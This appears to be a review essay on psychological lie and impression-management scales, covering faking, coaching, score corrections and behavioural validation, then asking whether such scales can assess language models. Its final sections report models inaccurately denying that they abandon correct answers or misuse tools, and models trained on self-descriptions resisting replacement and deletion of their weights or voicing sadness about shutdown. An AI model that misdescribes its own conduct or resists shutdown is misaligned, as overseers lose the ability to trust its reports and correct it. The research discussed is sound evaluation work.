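Sensitivity and specificity still don't answer the question that the psychologist usually has, which is how likely it is that a flagged person really faked. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common faking is among the people who take the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

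The base rate is the proportion of test-takers who fake. The numerator is the share of all test-takers who fake and are flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share who answer honestly but are still flagged.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 job applicants and 1,000 anonymous survey respondents complete a lie scale with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Thirty per cent of the applicants fake, compared with 5 per cent of the survey respondents.

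| | 30 per cent fake | 5 per cent fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakers | 300 | 50 |
| Honest people | 700 | 950 |
| Fakers flagged | 210 | 35 |
| Honest people flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 280 | 130 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 75% | 27% |

The scale is the same in both columns. The survey has so many honest people that the one in ten who are wrongly flagged outnumber all the fakers, and nearly three in four flags are wrong. A missing flag is better evidence of honesty in the survey, where about 98 per cent of unflagged people are honest, compared with 88 per cent in the hiring round.

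If sensitivity is 0.49, the value that corresponds to Baer and Miller's average difference, the chance that a flag is correct falls to 68 per cent in the hiring round and 20 per cent in the survey.

Nobody knows the base rate of faking with much confidence. Baer and Miller put it at about 30 per cent for settings such as hiring and custody evaluations. Mazza and colleagues cite estimates for custody cases that run from 20 to 74 per cent. With the scale in the table, a flag on a parent would be right 64 per cent of the time at the bottom of that range and 95 per cent at the top. Mazza and colleagues also cite a survey in which about half of job applicants admitted exaggerating qualities such as reliability, and over 60 per cent admitted playing down their faults. Those figures are high partly because they count even small exaggerations, and a scale that detects brazen lying may be much less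 sensitive to milder exaggeration.

### What coaching does

All these figures apply only to fakers who don't know how the scale works. A respondent who has read about the L scale can admit to a few small failings and give flattering answers only to the questions that matter.

Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, studied college students who had incentives to under-report symptoms on the MMPI-2. One group received no information about the validity scales, another received a general account and a third received a detailed one, while a comparison group took the test normally. The under-reporting scales effectively distinguished the uninformed fakers from the comparison group, but they were much worse at detecting fakers who had received either account, even the general one. At least one scale, the Wsd social desirability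 scale, showed promising resistance to coaching.

*Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF* (Bolinger, 2009) reported a more hopeful result. Students took the MMPI-2 normally, then took it again a week later after being coached to under-report. The L and K scales, in both their original and revised forms, still distinguished the two sessions.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Bolinger compared each student's coached answers with the same student's honest ones, which makes a small average shift easier to detect. A scale can show such a shift and still miss many of the coached fakers. Her comparison shows that coaching did not make faking undetectable, but not how much harder coaching made it to detect. Berry and his co-authors included an uncoached group to measure that.

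Coaching helps people who exaggerate their problems too. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a meta-analysis in which coaching about detection reduced the effect size by 40 per cent for the F scale, but only by about 10 per cent for Fp, a related scale made up of answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. After coaching, F still separated exaggerators from genuine respondents by 1.19 standard deviations, and Fp by 1.29. Rare symptoms seem to be harder to fake convincingly than ordinary modesty, perhaps because an exaggerator has to claim some symptoms and can't easily tell which ones real patients have, whereas someone who wants to look good only has to hold back a little.

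### People who fake without being told to

People told to fake may behave differently from people who fake for their own reasons. Mazza and her co-authors rewarded their volunteers with breakfast, whereas a parent in a custody case has far more to lose and more reason to be careful. The volunteers were also healthy, so the fakers among them had no illness to hide. Gonzalez and colleagues complain that most studies of under-reporting rely on students or other volunteers.

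In 1975 the psychologist Rolf Kroger questioned the validity scales, arguing that telling people to make the best possible impression practically guarantees that their faking will be detected. Real applicants often have a more specific aim. A man who wants to join the police might try to answer as a good officer would, which could include admitting that he sometimes loses his temper.

To study unprompted faking, researchers have given real job applicants the same questionnaire again when nothing depends on the result. In *Do applicants fake?*, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) asked people who had applied for a job to retake the personality test honestly. They counted only score changes too large to be explained by measurement error. Between 30 and 50 per cent of applicants had raised their scores when applying, depending on how strict that margin was. The inflation changed the ranking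 of applicants enough to affect who would have been hired.

Later work supports the basic finding but makes the size of the effect less certain. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies that tested the same people as applicants and in a low-stakes setting. On average, people scored moderately higher when they were applying. The effect was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first, the order Griffith and his co-authors used. One possible reason is that people who have already answered frankly hesitate to contradict themselves.

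Retesting applicants under honest conditions is a much better check on a lie scale than telling people to fake. If the scale measures faking, the applicants with the highest lie scores when they applied should show the largest drops in trait scores on the retest. Griffith and Peterson (2008) argue in *The Failure of Social Desirability Measures to Capture Applicant Faking Behavior* that the scales do not capture applicants' faking.

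An applicant can make every answer one step more favorable without making the emphatic claims that the Balanced Inventory counts, and a scrupulous applicant can get a high lie score by answering honestly. Experiments that tell people to fake don't reveal either problem, because those people make so many emphatic claims.

Some personnel psychologists argued that faking does little harm. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) found that correcting personality scores for socially desirable responding did not improve the prediction of job performance. This finding defends the trait inventory but is awkward for lie scales, because the correction could fail either because faking is harmless or because the scale used doesn't measure faking. If Griffith and Peterson are right that such scales don't measure faking, the result can't show that faking is harmless.

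The better evidence for the scales comes from settings where people have a reason to look good. After excluding anyone with random or fixed answers, Gonzalez and colleagues compared MMPI-2 results from 339 community volunteers, 344 people undergoing recruitment or assessment by an organisation, and 695 psychiatric outpatients. Under-reporting, as the scales measured it, was most common in the organisational group. The indicator that best distinguished the groups was a T-score of at least 65 on the L, K and S scales together, and people who met it also reported fewer symptoms on the clinical scales.

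So the scales do respond to real incentives, at least on average, but the comparison is weaker evidence for them than it looks. Test developers chose the S items because they were popular with job applicants, so that scale should separate applicants from volunteers whatever the cause. The lower clinical scores don't establish faking either. The organisational group had an average age of 27, and all of its members were working or studying. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but people in good mental health also report few symptoms and score high on K.

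## Studies comparing people's scale scores with their conduct

Psychologists disagree about whether high scores on lie and impression-management scales mostly reflect a flattering way of answering ("style") or real traits such as honesty and self-control ("substance"). The answer determines whether a high score is a reason to distrust a job applicant's other answers or to trust them.

To settle the dispute, researchers have compared lie scores with outside criteria, including the opinions of spouses and friends, performance at work, cheating for money, and reoffending. In many of these studies, they also tested whether "correcting" a trait score for the lie score made it a better predictor of the criterion. Whether the correction helps depends mainly on how the lie score relates to conduct.

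### When a correction helps and when it harms

The K-correction added points for defensiveness. Researchers today more often subtract points for socially desirable responding, by removing from the trait score whatever part of it the lie score predicts. With both scores expressed in standard deviations from the average, the calculation is:

corrected trait score = trait score − r(TL) × lie score

Here r(TL) is the correlation between the trait score and the lie scale. Write r(TB) for the trait score's correlation with behaviour, which is its validity as a predictor, and r(LB) for the lie scale's correlation with the same behaviour. The validity of the corrected score is then:

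corrected validity = [r(TB) − r(TL) × r(LB)] / √[1 − r(TL)²]

Suppose an agreeableness score correlates 0.30 with helpful behaviour and 0.40 with a lie scale. If the lie scale is uncorrelated with helpfulness, correcting the agreeableness score for it raises the score's correlation with helpfulness to 0.30 / √0.84, or 0.33, because the correction removes a part of the score unrelated to behaviour. If the lie scale correlates 0.15 with helpfulness, the corrected correlation falls to (0.30 − 0.06) / √0.84, or 0.26. In that case, people who claim many virtues are somewhat more helpful, so the correction removes some of the information that helped the score predict behaviour.

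| Lie scale's correlation with behaviour | Validity before correction | Validity after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With these figures, the correction lowers validity if the lie scale correlates more than about 0.06 with the behaviour of interest. The possible benefit is also small unless people who claim virtues behave worse than others. If the lie scale is unrelated to conduct, the correction raises validity by only 9 per cent, and the gain would be 2 per cent if the lie scale correlated 0.20 with the trait score instead of 0.40.

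Correcting for impression management can change individual scores much more than it changes average validity. Marta, the hospital applicant, got an agreeableness score 1.6 standard deviations above average by exaggerating, but scored zero for impression management. If a zero is one standard deviation below average, the correction raises her agreeableness to 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. Another applicant, Ruth, might get the same agreeableness score by answering accurately. If she truthfully reports that she doesn't gossip or break small rules, and this puts her two standard deviations above average for impression management, her corrected score is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. The hospital would then rank Marta well above Ruth, although their original scores were equal.

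### What spouses, friends and employers report

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, ran the best-known test of using such scales to correct self-reports. They collected self-reports of neuroticism, extraversion and openness from 215 people aged 27 to 89, and ratings of the same traits from their spouses. The respondents also completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale and the lie scale from the Eysenck Personality Inventory. If those scales measured exaggeration, correcting for it should have brought the self-reports closer to the spouses' ratings. In most cases the correction moved them further apart.

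The clearest numbers are for neuroticism and come from a critique of the study in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019). Self-reported and spouse-rated neuroticism correlated at .58 before the correction and .49 after it. The Marlowe-Crowne score correlated −.49 with self-reported neuroticism. If the researchers applied the formula above, the drop implies a correlation of about −.31 between people's Marlowe-Crowne scores and their spouses' ratings, meaning that people who claimed more virtues tended to have spouses who rated them as less neurotic.

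The evidence for the other two traits is much weaker. The Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated only .15 with extraversion and −.13 with openness, and Vésteinsdóttir and her co-authors point out that removing such a weak correlate can hardly change anything. McCrae and Costa's respondents were also anonymous volunteers with no particular reason to exaggerate.

The critique mainly challenges the assumption that a spouse is a neutral judge. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues recruited 70 couples in Iceland. One partner in each couple completed a personality inventory about themselves, and the other completed it about their partner. Both also completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale about themselves. Spouses who claimed more virtues for themselves tended to rate their partners more favourably. Their Marlowe-Crowne scores correlated −.27 with the neuroticism they attributed to their partners, .24 with agreeableness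 and .33 with conscientiousness. The researchers reason that one person's Marlowe-Crowne score can't describe another person's character, so the correlations must come from a shared habit of giving favourable answers.

That conclusion is a little hasty. Considerate people may marry considerate people, in which case a spouse's virtues would be evidence of the partner's. Bias in the spouses also does not easily explain McCrae and Costa's result, because it could do so only if respondents who gave flattering answers tended to have spouses who did the same. Even if partners' Marlowe-Crowne scores correlated at .50, multiplying that by the −.27 found in Iceland would give a correlation of about −.14 between a respondent's lie score and the spouse's rating, less than half the −.31 that the drop implies. The −.27 is a rough figure because it comes from only 70 couples, so bias may explain more than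 this, but probably not the whole result.

Using several judges makes a study less dependent on one spouse, who may be biased by loyalty. In *On the invalidity of validity scales*, Piedmont, McCrae and colleagues (2000) had two acquaintances rate each of 178 volunteers, who also completed two long personality inventories. The researchers tried several types of validity scale and found none of practical use in this sample. A partial replication with 1,728 people also found no consistent support for the scales. Friends can be biased too, and the participants were again volunteers. But the result still matters for research, because much of psychology's data comes from volunteers with little at stake.

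Other studies asked acquaintances about the virtues that high scorers claim. In *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig proposed that the impression-management half of the Balanced Inventory mostly measures honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Their main study included 1,106 students and people who knew them well. If they are right, a scale that psychologists use to spot liars tends to pick out honest people.

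Uziel (2014), in *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, argues that the scales reflect a related but different trait, self-control that people exert mainly around others. One of his studies asked 99 people, who were not anonymous, to describe their actual and ideal selves. People who claim to be nearly ideal are probably boasting. By this measure, people with high impression-management scores were relatively humble, while those with high self-deceptive enhancement boasted. In a study of 70 pairs of acquaintances, self-reports and reports by the other person agreed strongly for impression management but not for self-deceptive enhancement. In another 95 pairs, acquaintances confirmed the strong self-control claimed by high scorers on impression management, but not that claimed by high scorers on self-deceptive enhancement.

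These results suggest that, at least among people with little to gain, claims never to gossip (impression management) have some basis, whereas claims never to regret a decision (self-deceptive enhancement) look more like vanity. This reverses the usual reading of the Balanced Inventory, which treats impression management as deliberate falsehood and self-deceptive enhancement as a more innocent error. Researchers often recommend adjusting for impression management and ignoring self-deceptive enhancement, but that may be adjusting for the wrong scale.

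Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, tested the self-control idea outside the laboratory. For ten days, 154 students answered a text-message survey three times a day, reporting whether they were alone or with others and how much self-control they had at that moment. Across 4,264 reports, students with high impression-management scores reported more self-control with others than alone, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while those with low scores reported no difference. The pattern fits the theory, but the effect is small, and because the students rated themselves, those who exaggerate on the Balanced Inventory could well have exaggerated in the survey too.

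Affection is less likely to bias employers' records than a friend's opinion. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, pooled the research on social desirability scales at work and in education. The scales did not predict job performance, school success, task performance or counterproductive behaviour such as breaking rules at work. They did correlate with emotional stability and conscientiousness, which Ones and her colleagues regard as real differences between people.

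The formula explains why correcting for social desirability did not improve the prediction of job performance. When a lie scale has little relation to the criterion and the trait scores predict it only moderately, a correction can improve prediction very little. The lack of a relation between lie scale scores and counterproductive behaviour is harder to explain under the substance interpretation, because people who are truly more honest should break fewer rules at work. Perhaps supervisors seldom catch minor misconduct, or applicants exaggerate enough to obscure real differences in honesty.

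### Cheating, sharing and reoffending

Researchers can test whether people who claim to be honest are honest by giving them a chance to cheat. Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues (2015), in *Dishonest responding or true virtue?*, gave people the impression-management scale when their answers had no consequences for them, and a task in which they could earn money by lying anonymously. In a common version of such tasks, people toss a coin twice in private and win a prize if they report two heads. A quarter of honest players will win. If 40 per cent report a win, about one in five of the losers must have lied, since (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. Researchers can't tell which players lied, but they can compare the rates of lying for high and low scorers on a questionnaire.

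In the study by Zettler and colleagues, people with low impression-management scores cheated more. This is strong evidence against treating a high score as a sign of dishonesty in ordinary research, because the study measured behaviour, participants gained by cheating, and anonymity removed most of the reason to try to look good. A high score may mean something different in hiring, where someone willing to lie about a coin toss also has a reason to lie on the questionnaire.

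Müller and Moshagen (2019) found both kinds of evidence in the same participants, who played the dictator game once hypothetically and once for real money. In this game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another player who has no say. According to Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, people with higher impression-management scores showed a larger gap between their hypothetical and their real giving, as one would expect of people who want to seem generous. Yet the high scorers also behaved less dishonestly in a cheating task. Both findings could be true of someone who avoids cheating but exaggerates their generosity.

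Lanz and colleagues then conducted a meta-analysis of lie scales and economic games. It covers 41 samples with 8,980 people, who played the dictator game or one of five other games in which players can help others at a cost to themselves. Social desirability scores correlated .04 with generous or cooperative play. Analyzing the scales and settings separately changed this correlation little.

| Comparison | Number of samples | Correlation with prosocial play |
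|---|---|---|
| All scales together | 41 | .04 |
| Impression management (Balanced Inventory) | 6 | .07 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement (Balanced Inventory) | 6 | .03 |
| Games for real money | 29 | .02 |
| Hypothetical games | 9 | .07 |
| Online studies | 14 | .02 |
| Laboratory and other offline studies | 24 | .04 |

The slightly higher correlation in hypothetical games suggests a little posturing, since participants gave away no real money. But people who care about their audience should have been more generous in the laboratory, where an experimenter could see or infer what they kept. The correlation there was almost the same as online.

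Lanz and her or his co-authors expected a negative correlation if the scales measure exaggeration and a positive one if they measure virtue.

They take the near-zero result as a sign that the scales measure a mixture of the two, and recommend that researchers and practitioners stop using the scales.

The recommendation may be right, but a correlation near zero doesn't show that a scale fails to measure exaggeration. If generous and stingy people exaggerate equally often, even a perfect measure of exaggeration would have no correlation with generosity. The correlation would be negative only if stingy people exaggerated more. That is plausible, since they have more to hide, but it is a separate assumption. The result is also compatible with a scale that measures nothing relevant to sharing money. And a single decision in a game is a noisy sample of a person's kindness, so even a good measure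 of kindness might correlate with it only weakly.

The meta-analytic estimates of the correlation between lie scales and behaviour fall on either side of 0.06, the break-even value in the earlier example. Correcting the agreeableness score would raise its validity from 0.30 to 0.31 if the lie scale correlated 0.04 with behaviour, and would leave it at 0.30 after rounding if the correlation were 0.07. The correction would rearrange the individual scores, including Marta's and Ruth's, for no real gain in accuracy.

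Studies of offenders compare scores with a more serious outcome, reoffending. Mills, Loza and Kroner reported in 2003 that offenders with higher impression-management scores were less likely to reoffend. A prison psychologist who took high scores as evidence of deceit and raised the estimated risk would have adjusted it in the wrong direction. One possible explanation for the finding is that offenders who know and care what others approve of find it easier to follow the rules after release. If so, the scores would give useful information about them even if some of their answers were untrue.

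### Whether a high score makes other answers less trustworthy

Psychologists often leave trait scores uncorrected and treat a high lie score only as a warning about the rest of the test. If the warning is sound, trait scores should predict behaviour less well among people with high lie scores than among everyone else. Statisticians call this moderation, and it is a different claim from saying that subtracting the lie score improves prediction.

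In *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance*, McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010) searched for studies that had tested either claim against a criterion. They found only 41, despite a century of debate about response bias. They had enough studies from personality assessment and the workplace to conclude that the support was weak there, but too few from disability claims and forensic work to conclude much.

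The review drew sharp replies. Rohling and colleagues objected in 2011 that its criteria for including studies were too narrow and that it had overlooked evidence of moderation. They considered the case for bias indicators strongest in clinical neuropsychology, but much of the evidence there concerns people who exaggerate impairments or make too little effort on memory tests, and it can't be assumed to apply to a scale that measures claims to uncommon virtues. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, Morey defended the indicators in the Personality Assessment Inventory, Morey's own clinical questionnaire, and argued that the available research shows moderation despite the limitations of the field studies that McGrath and his co-authors preferred.

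One such limitation is that when few people exaggerate, it is hard to detect whether trait scores predict behaviour less well among people with high lie scores. Suppose a trait score correlates 0.30 with behaviour among most people, but only 0.10 among the tenth with the highest lie scores. A high lie score would then be a useful warning to trust the trait score less. Yet a study of 500 people would include only 50 high scorers, and it would find a statistically significant difference between the two correlations only about one time in four. Even many null results from studies like this are weak evidence that the warning is useless.

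Still, the burden of proof should fall on those who use the scales. A psychologist who discounts a person's answers because of a high lie score is making a claim about that person, and few studies justify that claim. Experiments in which volunteers fake on request can't substitute for such studies.

### What the scales can support in different settings

Much of the disagreement is easier to understand when the setting is considered. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* (Lönnqvist, Paunonen and colleagues, 2007) reports on two groups of army officer trainees (57 and 62 people) who were tested when they applied for their programme and again three years later. The trainees generally gave more desirable answers as applicants, so the situation affected their scores. But those who scored high relative to the others the first time also tended to do so the second time, as one would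 expect of a lasting trait. Officer training could have changed some of them in the meantime, though it probably didn't make them more willing to admit faults.

An applicant's score therefore reflects both the person and the situation in which they took the test. An employer who compares it with norms from anonymous volunteers will flag too many people, because applicants as a group score higher. Comparing applicants with one another avoids this error, but some of the remaining differences will reflect real differences in conduct.

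In hiring, custody cases and clinics, a very high score can justify a closer look, such as an interview, a records check or a conversation with someone who knows the person. It can't justify a finding that the person lied, and rejecting all high scorers would exclude some people like Ruth as well as exaggerators. A low score doesn't guarantee candour either, as Marta's zero shows. The case for screening is weaker still in anonymous research with nothing at stake. Evidence from friends and from cheating tasks suggests that people with high impression-management scores in such research tend to be more honest, so a researcher who deletes their responses may be deleting the more reliable ones.

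Using lie scores to correct trait scores has the poorest record. Neither the spouse studies nor the workplace research found that correction made trait scores more accurate, and the arithmetic shows why it can so easily make them less accurate. It could be worthwhile in a particular setting if a researcher had measured the relevant behaviour there and found that people who claim many virtues behave no better than others, or behave worse. Likewise, before subtracting anything from a language model's agreeableness score, a researcher would need to know how lie scores relate to the conduct of models, which can't be learned from human data.

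Researchers also use lie scales as statistical controls when correlating one self-report with another. Suppose self-reported agreeableness correlates 0.30 with self-reported volunteering, and each correlates 0.40 with a lie scale. Controlling for the lie scale reduces the correlation to (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 0.17. If the lie scale measures exaggeration, the lower figure is closer to the truth, because some of the original correlation came from people who flattered themselves on both questionnaires. If it measures real virtue, the higher figure is closer, because the control has removed some of the real differences in kindness that lead people to volunteer. Researchers can reasonably report both figures, as long as they don't present the lower one as free of bias.

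Some alternatives try to reduce flattering answers instead of measuring them. In the randomized response technique, discussed by Lanz et al., a respondent might toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person has used drugs, for example. If 60 per cent of people say "yes" to a question about drug use, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate of drug use is 20 per cent. The method needs large samples and confuses some respondents. It also yields only group averages, so it can help a survey researcher but not an employer choosing between two applicants.

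## Whether the reasoning behind a lie scale holds for a language model

A psychologist who distrusts someone's answers because of a high lie score relies on five assumptions. With people they are often close enough to true that nobody spells them out:

1. Hardly anyone has all the virtues on the scale, so a respondent who claims them all is probably wrong about some.
2. The items apply to the respondent.
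3. Whatever raised the answers to these items also raised the answers to the trait items.
4. There is a comparable population, which shows how many virtues respondents usually claim.
5. The respondent has not prepared for the scale.

A researcher who gives the scale to a language model has to make the same assumptions. If the virtues are common among models, or the items don't apply to them, the scale will flag truthful answers. It will also miss false answers if the model has in effect prepared for the scale.

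### Virtues a model may really have

When a person agrees with an item about never having dropped litter, a psychologist has some reason to doubt the answer, because most people have dropped litter at some point. The same answer from a chatbot is true, because a chatbot has never held any litter to drop. This also applies to an item about never having driven off without checking the tyres, because a chatbot has never driven.

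A claim is evidence of exaggeration only to the extent that exaggerators make it more often than candid respondents do. Suppose 90 per cent of exaggerators and 15 per cent of candid people claim never to have littered. The claim then multiplies the odds that a person is exaggerating by six (0.90 / 0.15). If all chatbots make the claim, whether candid or exaggerating, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More items of this kind would raise a chatbot's lie score without adding any evidence.

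The obvious fix is to use virtues that no current model has, such as never abandoning a correct answer because a user objected. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested something close to this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models abandoned correct answers to exam questions under pushback, and prompted the models to predict their own rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted zero for every subject, although it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. The models almost always denied both this behaviour and misusing tools under pressure.

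Models do claim some virtues falsely, but a list of those virtues will go out of date. Human failings change slowly enough for L items written around 1940 to remain in use. A developer, however, could stop a model giving way to users in its next release, and an item that scores "I don't give way to users" as a false claim would then be wrong. Researchers would have to test each new model's behaviour before using the item. The test would already show them how the model behaves in that respect, so the item would be useful only as a sample of how accurately the model describes itself in general.

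### What the items refer to

Some items are hard to call true or false of a model. A chatbot's claim never to have littered could be called true, or it could be called meaningless, because a chatbot can't litter and so deserves no credit for not doing it. The claim might also describe a role the model is playing, if it is answering as a tidy and considerate person would. An item about having only good habits is a little easier to judge, because chatbots do have habits, such as adding unwanted disclaimers.

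*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) dropped 17 of the 33 Marlowe-Crowne statements because they describe emotions, thoughts or dealings with the physical world that a model doesn't have. That seems sensible, but human norms and cut-offs for the full scale don't apply to the remaining 16.

Even the items that remain contain the word "I". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, list several things that a model's "I" could refer to, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the single running conversation, and the whole family of related models. The referent can determine whether "I have never lied" is true, because a conversation that has just started contains no lies yet, even though the same weights have very probably produced one for another user. Before any special training, the five models that Hao and Ho tested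 almost never treated an identical copy of themselves as themselves. If they interpret "I" in lie items the same way, "I have never lied" could be true at the start of every conversation.

The role in which a model answers is just as unclear. Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to answer as themselves and then as a typical person. The quarter of models least likely to admit distress endorsed such items at .19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at .47 when answering as a typical person. If a questionnaire written for people doesn't specify whom to describe, a model could answer in either role.

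Researchers can write items about things that chatbots do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 such items, on behaviors such as refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. The answers formed five consistent scales, but the scores had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of how the same models behaved. Asking about things chatbots do makes the answers possible to check, but it doesn't make them accurate. Contreras also avoided absolute words like "always" and "never", which lie items depend on.

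Rewriting can also break an item. Plisiecki and colleagues found that when they turned statements about experience into functional ones ("I process..."), the items no longer fit with the rest of the scale for warmth and meaning. A virtue reworded to suit a machine may no longer have much to do with the trait answers it is supposed to check.

### Whether lie items and trait items rise together

In people, a motive usually links answers on the lie scale to answers on the personality items. An applicant who wants the job claims to be both blameless and agreeable. The inference from one set of answers to the other can work for a model without a motive, as Cacioli (2026) argues for validity screening in general in *Before You Interpret the Profile*. It still requires some shared influence that raises scores on both sets of items.

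Yea-saying and nay-saying are the most obvious candidates in models for a tendency that raises both lie scores and trait scores, but neither fits. Nay-saying raises the score on a lie scale like L, but it leaves the score on a balanced agreeableness scale unchanged and lowers the score on one with mostly forward-keyed items. The high lie score then wrongly indicates that the trait score is inflated, when it is accurate or too low.

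The usual statistical checks would not reveal this mistake. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments and found that models' answers looked most consistent where the keying was most lopsided. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how consistent answers are across items, reached .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. A lie scale with every item keyed "false" would therefore appear highly reliable when given to models. The problem was already known in 2023, when *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reported that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

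Balanced keying removes that tendency, but what remains could still include a general push towards approved answers. Models have the information this would require. Okada and colleagues found that models' ratings of how desirable traits are closely matched human norms for 500 English adjectives. There is also some evidence of such a push. When Blandfort and Pawar's questions were about the model itself instead of "capable AI agents in general", predicted rates of harmful behaviour were lower by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over six tests, and predicted scores on exam questions were higher. Both shifts make the model look better, although they concern quite different behaviour.

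Plisiecki and colleagues' results, however, are evidence against a single tendency to look good. In base models, warm claims about oneself are entangled with admissions of distress and flaws, and post-training separates the two. It increased the warm claims in models of all sizes but reduced the admissions mainly in larger ones. Agreeableness items resemble the warm claims, while lie items, which are mostly about small failings, look more like the admissions. If one tendency were behind both, models that claimed more warmth would admit to fewer flaws. Across 41 models, the correlation between the two was weak and, if anything, positive (.27).

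That result is the best evidence against the assumption, but it is not a direct test because many of the items concern anxiety and loss of control instead of petty misconduct. A researcher could run a direct test with fairly few resources by giving balanced sets of lie items and trait items to the same models before and after post-training and checking whether the two scores rise together.

### Two models with the same answers

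Suppose a developer trains model A only on questionnaires, rewarding the approved answer to each item, and trains model B only on good conduct, such as patient replies and prompt admissions of error. Both models then claim every virtue on the lie scale and get the same high agreeableness score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness score | high | high |
| Virtues claimed | all | all |
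| Conduct | unchanged | improved |
| Artifact of optimization? | yes | no |

The lie scale can't separate the two models, because the score is calculated from their answers and their answers are the same. Changing the cut-off would flag both models or clear both, and a correction would subtract the same amount from each. This is an extreme case of the problem with Ruth, the honest hospital applicant with a high lie score. A psychologist can hope that few applicants are as good as Ruth, but a developer might train any number of models to behave like B.

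Real post-training does some of both, and a little algebra shows what a useful lie scale would need. Let *c* be the part of a model's rise in agreeableness that comes with better conduct, and *q* the part that comes only from learning to give approved answers:

trait gain = c + q

lie-score gain = a × c + k × q

The numbers *a* and *k* are the amounts by which one point of each kind raises the lie score. If they are equal, the lie-score gain is just a multiple of the trait gain and contains no new information. If *k* is larger, a researcher can solve for the part of the gain that is an artifact:

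q = (lie-score gain − a × trait gain) / (k − a)

For example, if *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.8, a model that gained 4 points of agreeableness and 2 points on the lie scale would have *q* = (2 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 2, so half of its agreeableness gain would be an artifact. Nobody knows the values of *a* and *k*. Researchers could estimate them by training some models like A and others like B, although the estimates might not hold for models trained in other ways.

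Asking about virtues that no model has offers the best chance of making *k* larger than *a*. Model A would claim these virtues because they sound good, and B would deny them if it described itself accurately, but nothing in B's training ensures that it does. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behaviour, the predictions correlated .24 with what the models did. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour, at .35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. If so, B would probably claim the impossible virtues too, because assistants typically do.

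There is some evidence that training a model's conduct also changes how it describes itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had learned broad bad habits from narrow training data, such as sets of obvious lies. Its method of eliciting self-reports sometimes produced admissions more general than the training examples, such as "I give false information". Those models had changed conspicuously, and the method was far more elaborate than a questionnaire, so an ordinary lie scale may well miss subtler differences between A and B.

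One could also doubt that a model like A can exist for long, since training a model to call itself kind might make it somewhat kinder. Hao and Ho trained models on neutral statements about what the models are, filtering out anything that expressed a value, preference or intention, and the models' choices still changed. Those trained to identify with their weights, for instance, became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. Across the study, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the expected direction. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a similar result from other researchers, in which training models to claim consciousness led them to express new preferences, such as sadness about shutdown, with larger effects in some models than in others.

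If that happened, part of A's score would turn out to be accurate. But Hao and Ho measured choices between labelled options in written scenarios, which are closer to questionnaire answers than to how a model behaves after a user has been rude to it for an hour. Their results make A less likely in its pure form, but they don't show that a model that claims to be virtuous also behaves virtuously.

### Norms from models trained to please

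Someone who claims 13 of 15 uncommon virtues looks suspicious only by comparison with other people. Suppose that people claim 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that chatbots claim 13, with a standard deviation of 1. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

| Virtues claimed | T-score by human norms | T-score by chatbot norms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 13 | 95 | 50 |
| 15 | 105 | 70 |

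Human norms flag all three chatbots. By chatbot norms, the one that claims 13 virtues looks exactly average, and the one that claims 10 looks unusually frank. If all chatbots exaggerate, one that exaggerates as much as the rest will look normal by chatbot norms.

Finding enough chatbots is also difficult. Cacioli calculated reference values from 20 models and calls those models a derivation sample that still needs replication. Contreras points out that the 25 models in that study are not independent, because several come from the same developers and share training data. Models from different developers may not add much variety either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees. On a similarity index from 0 to 1, models from the same company averaged 0.77 and models from different companies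 averaged 0.73. Models answering as themselves might differ more.

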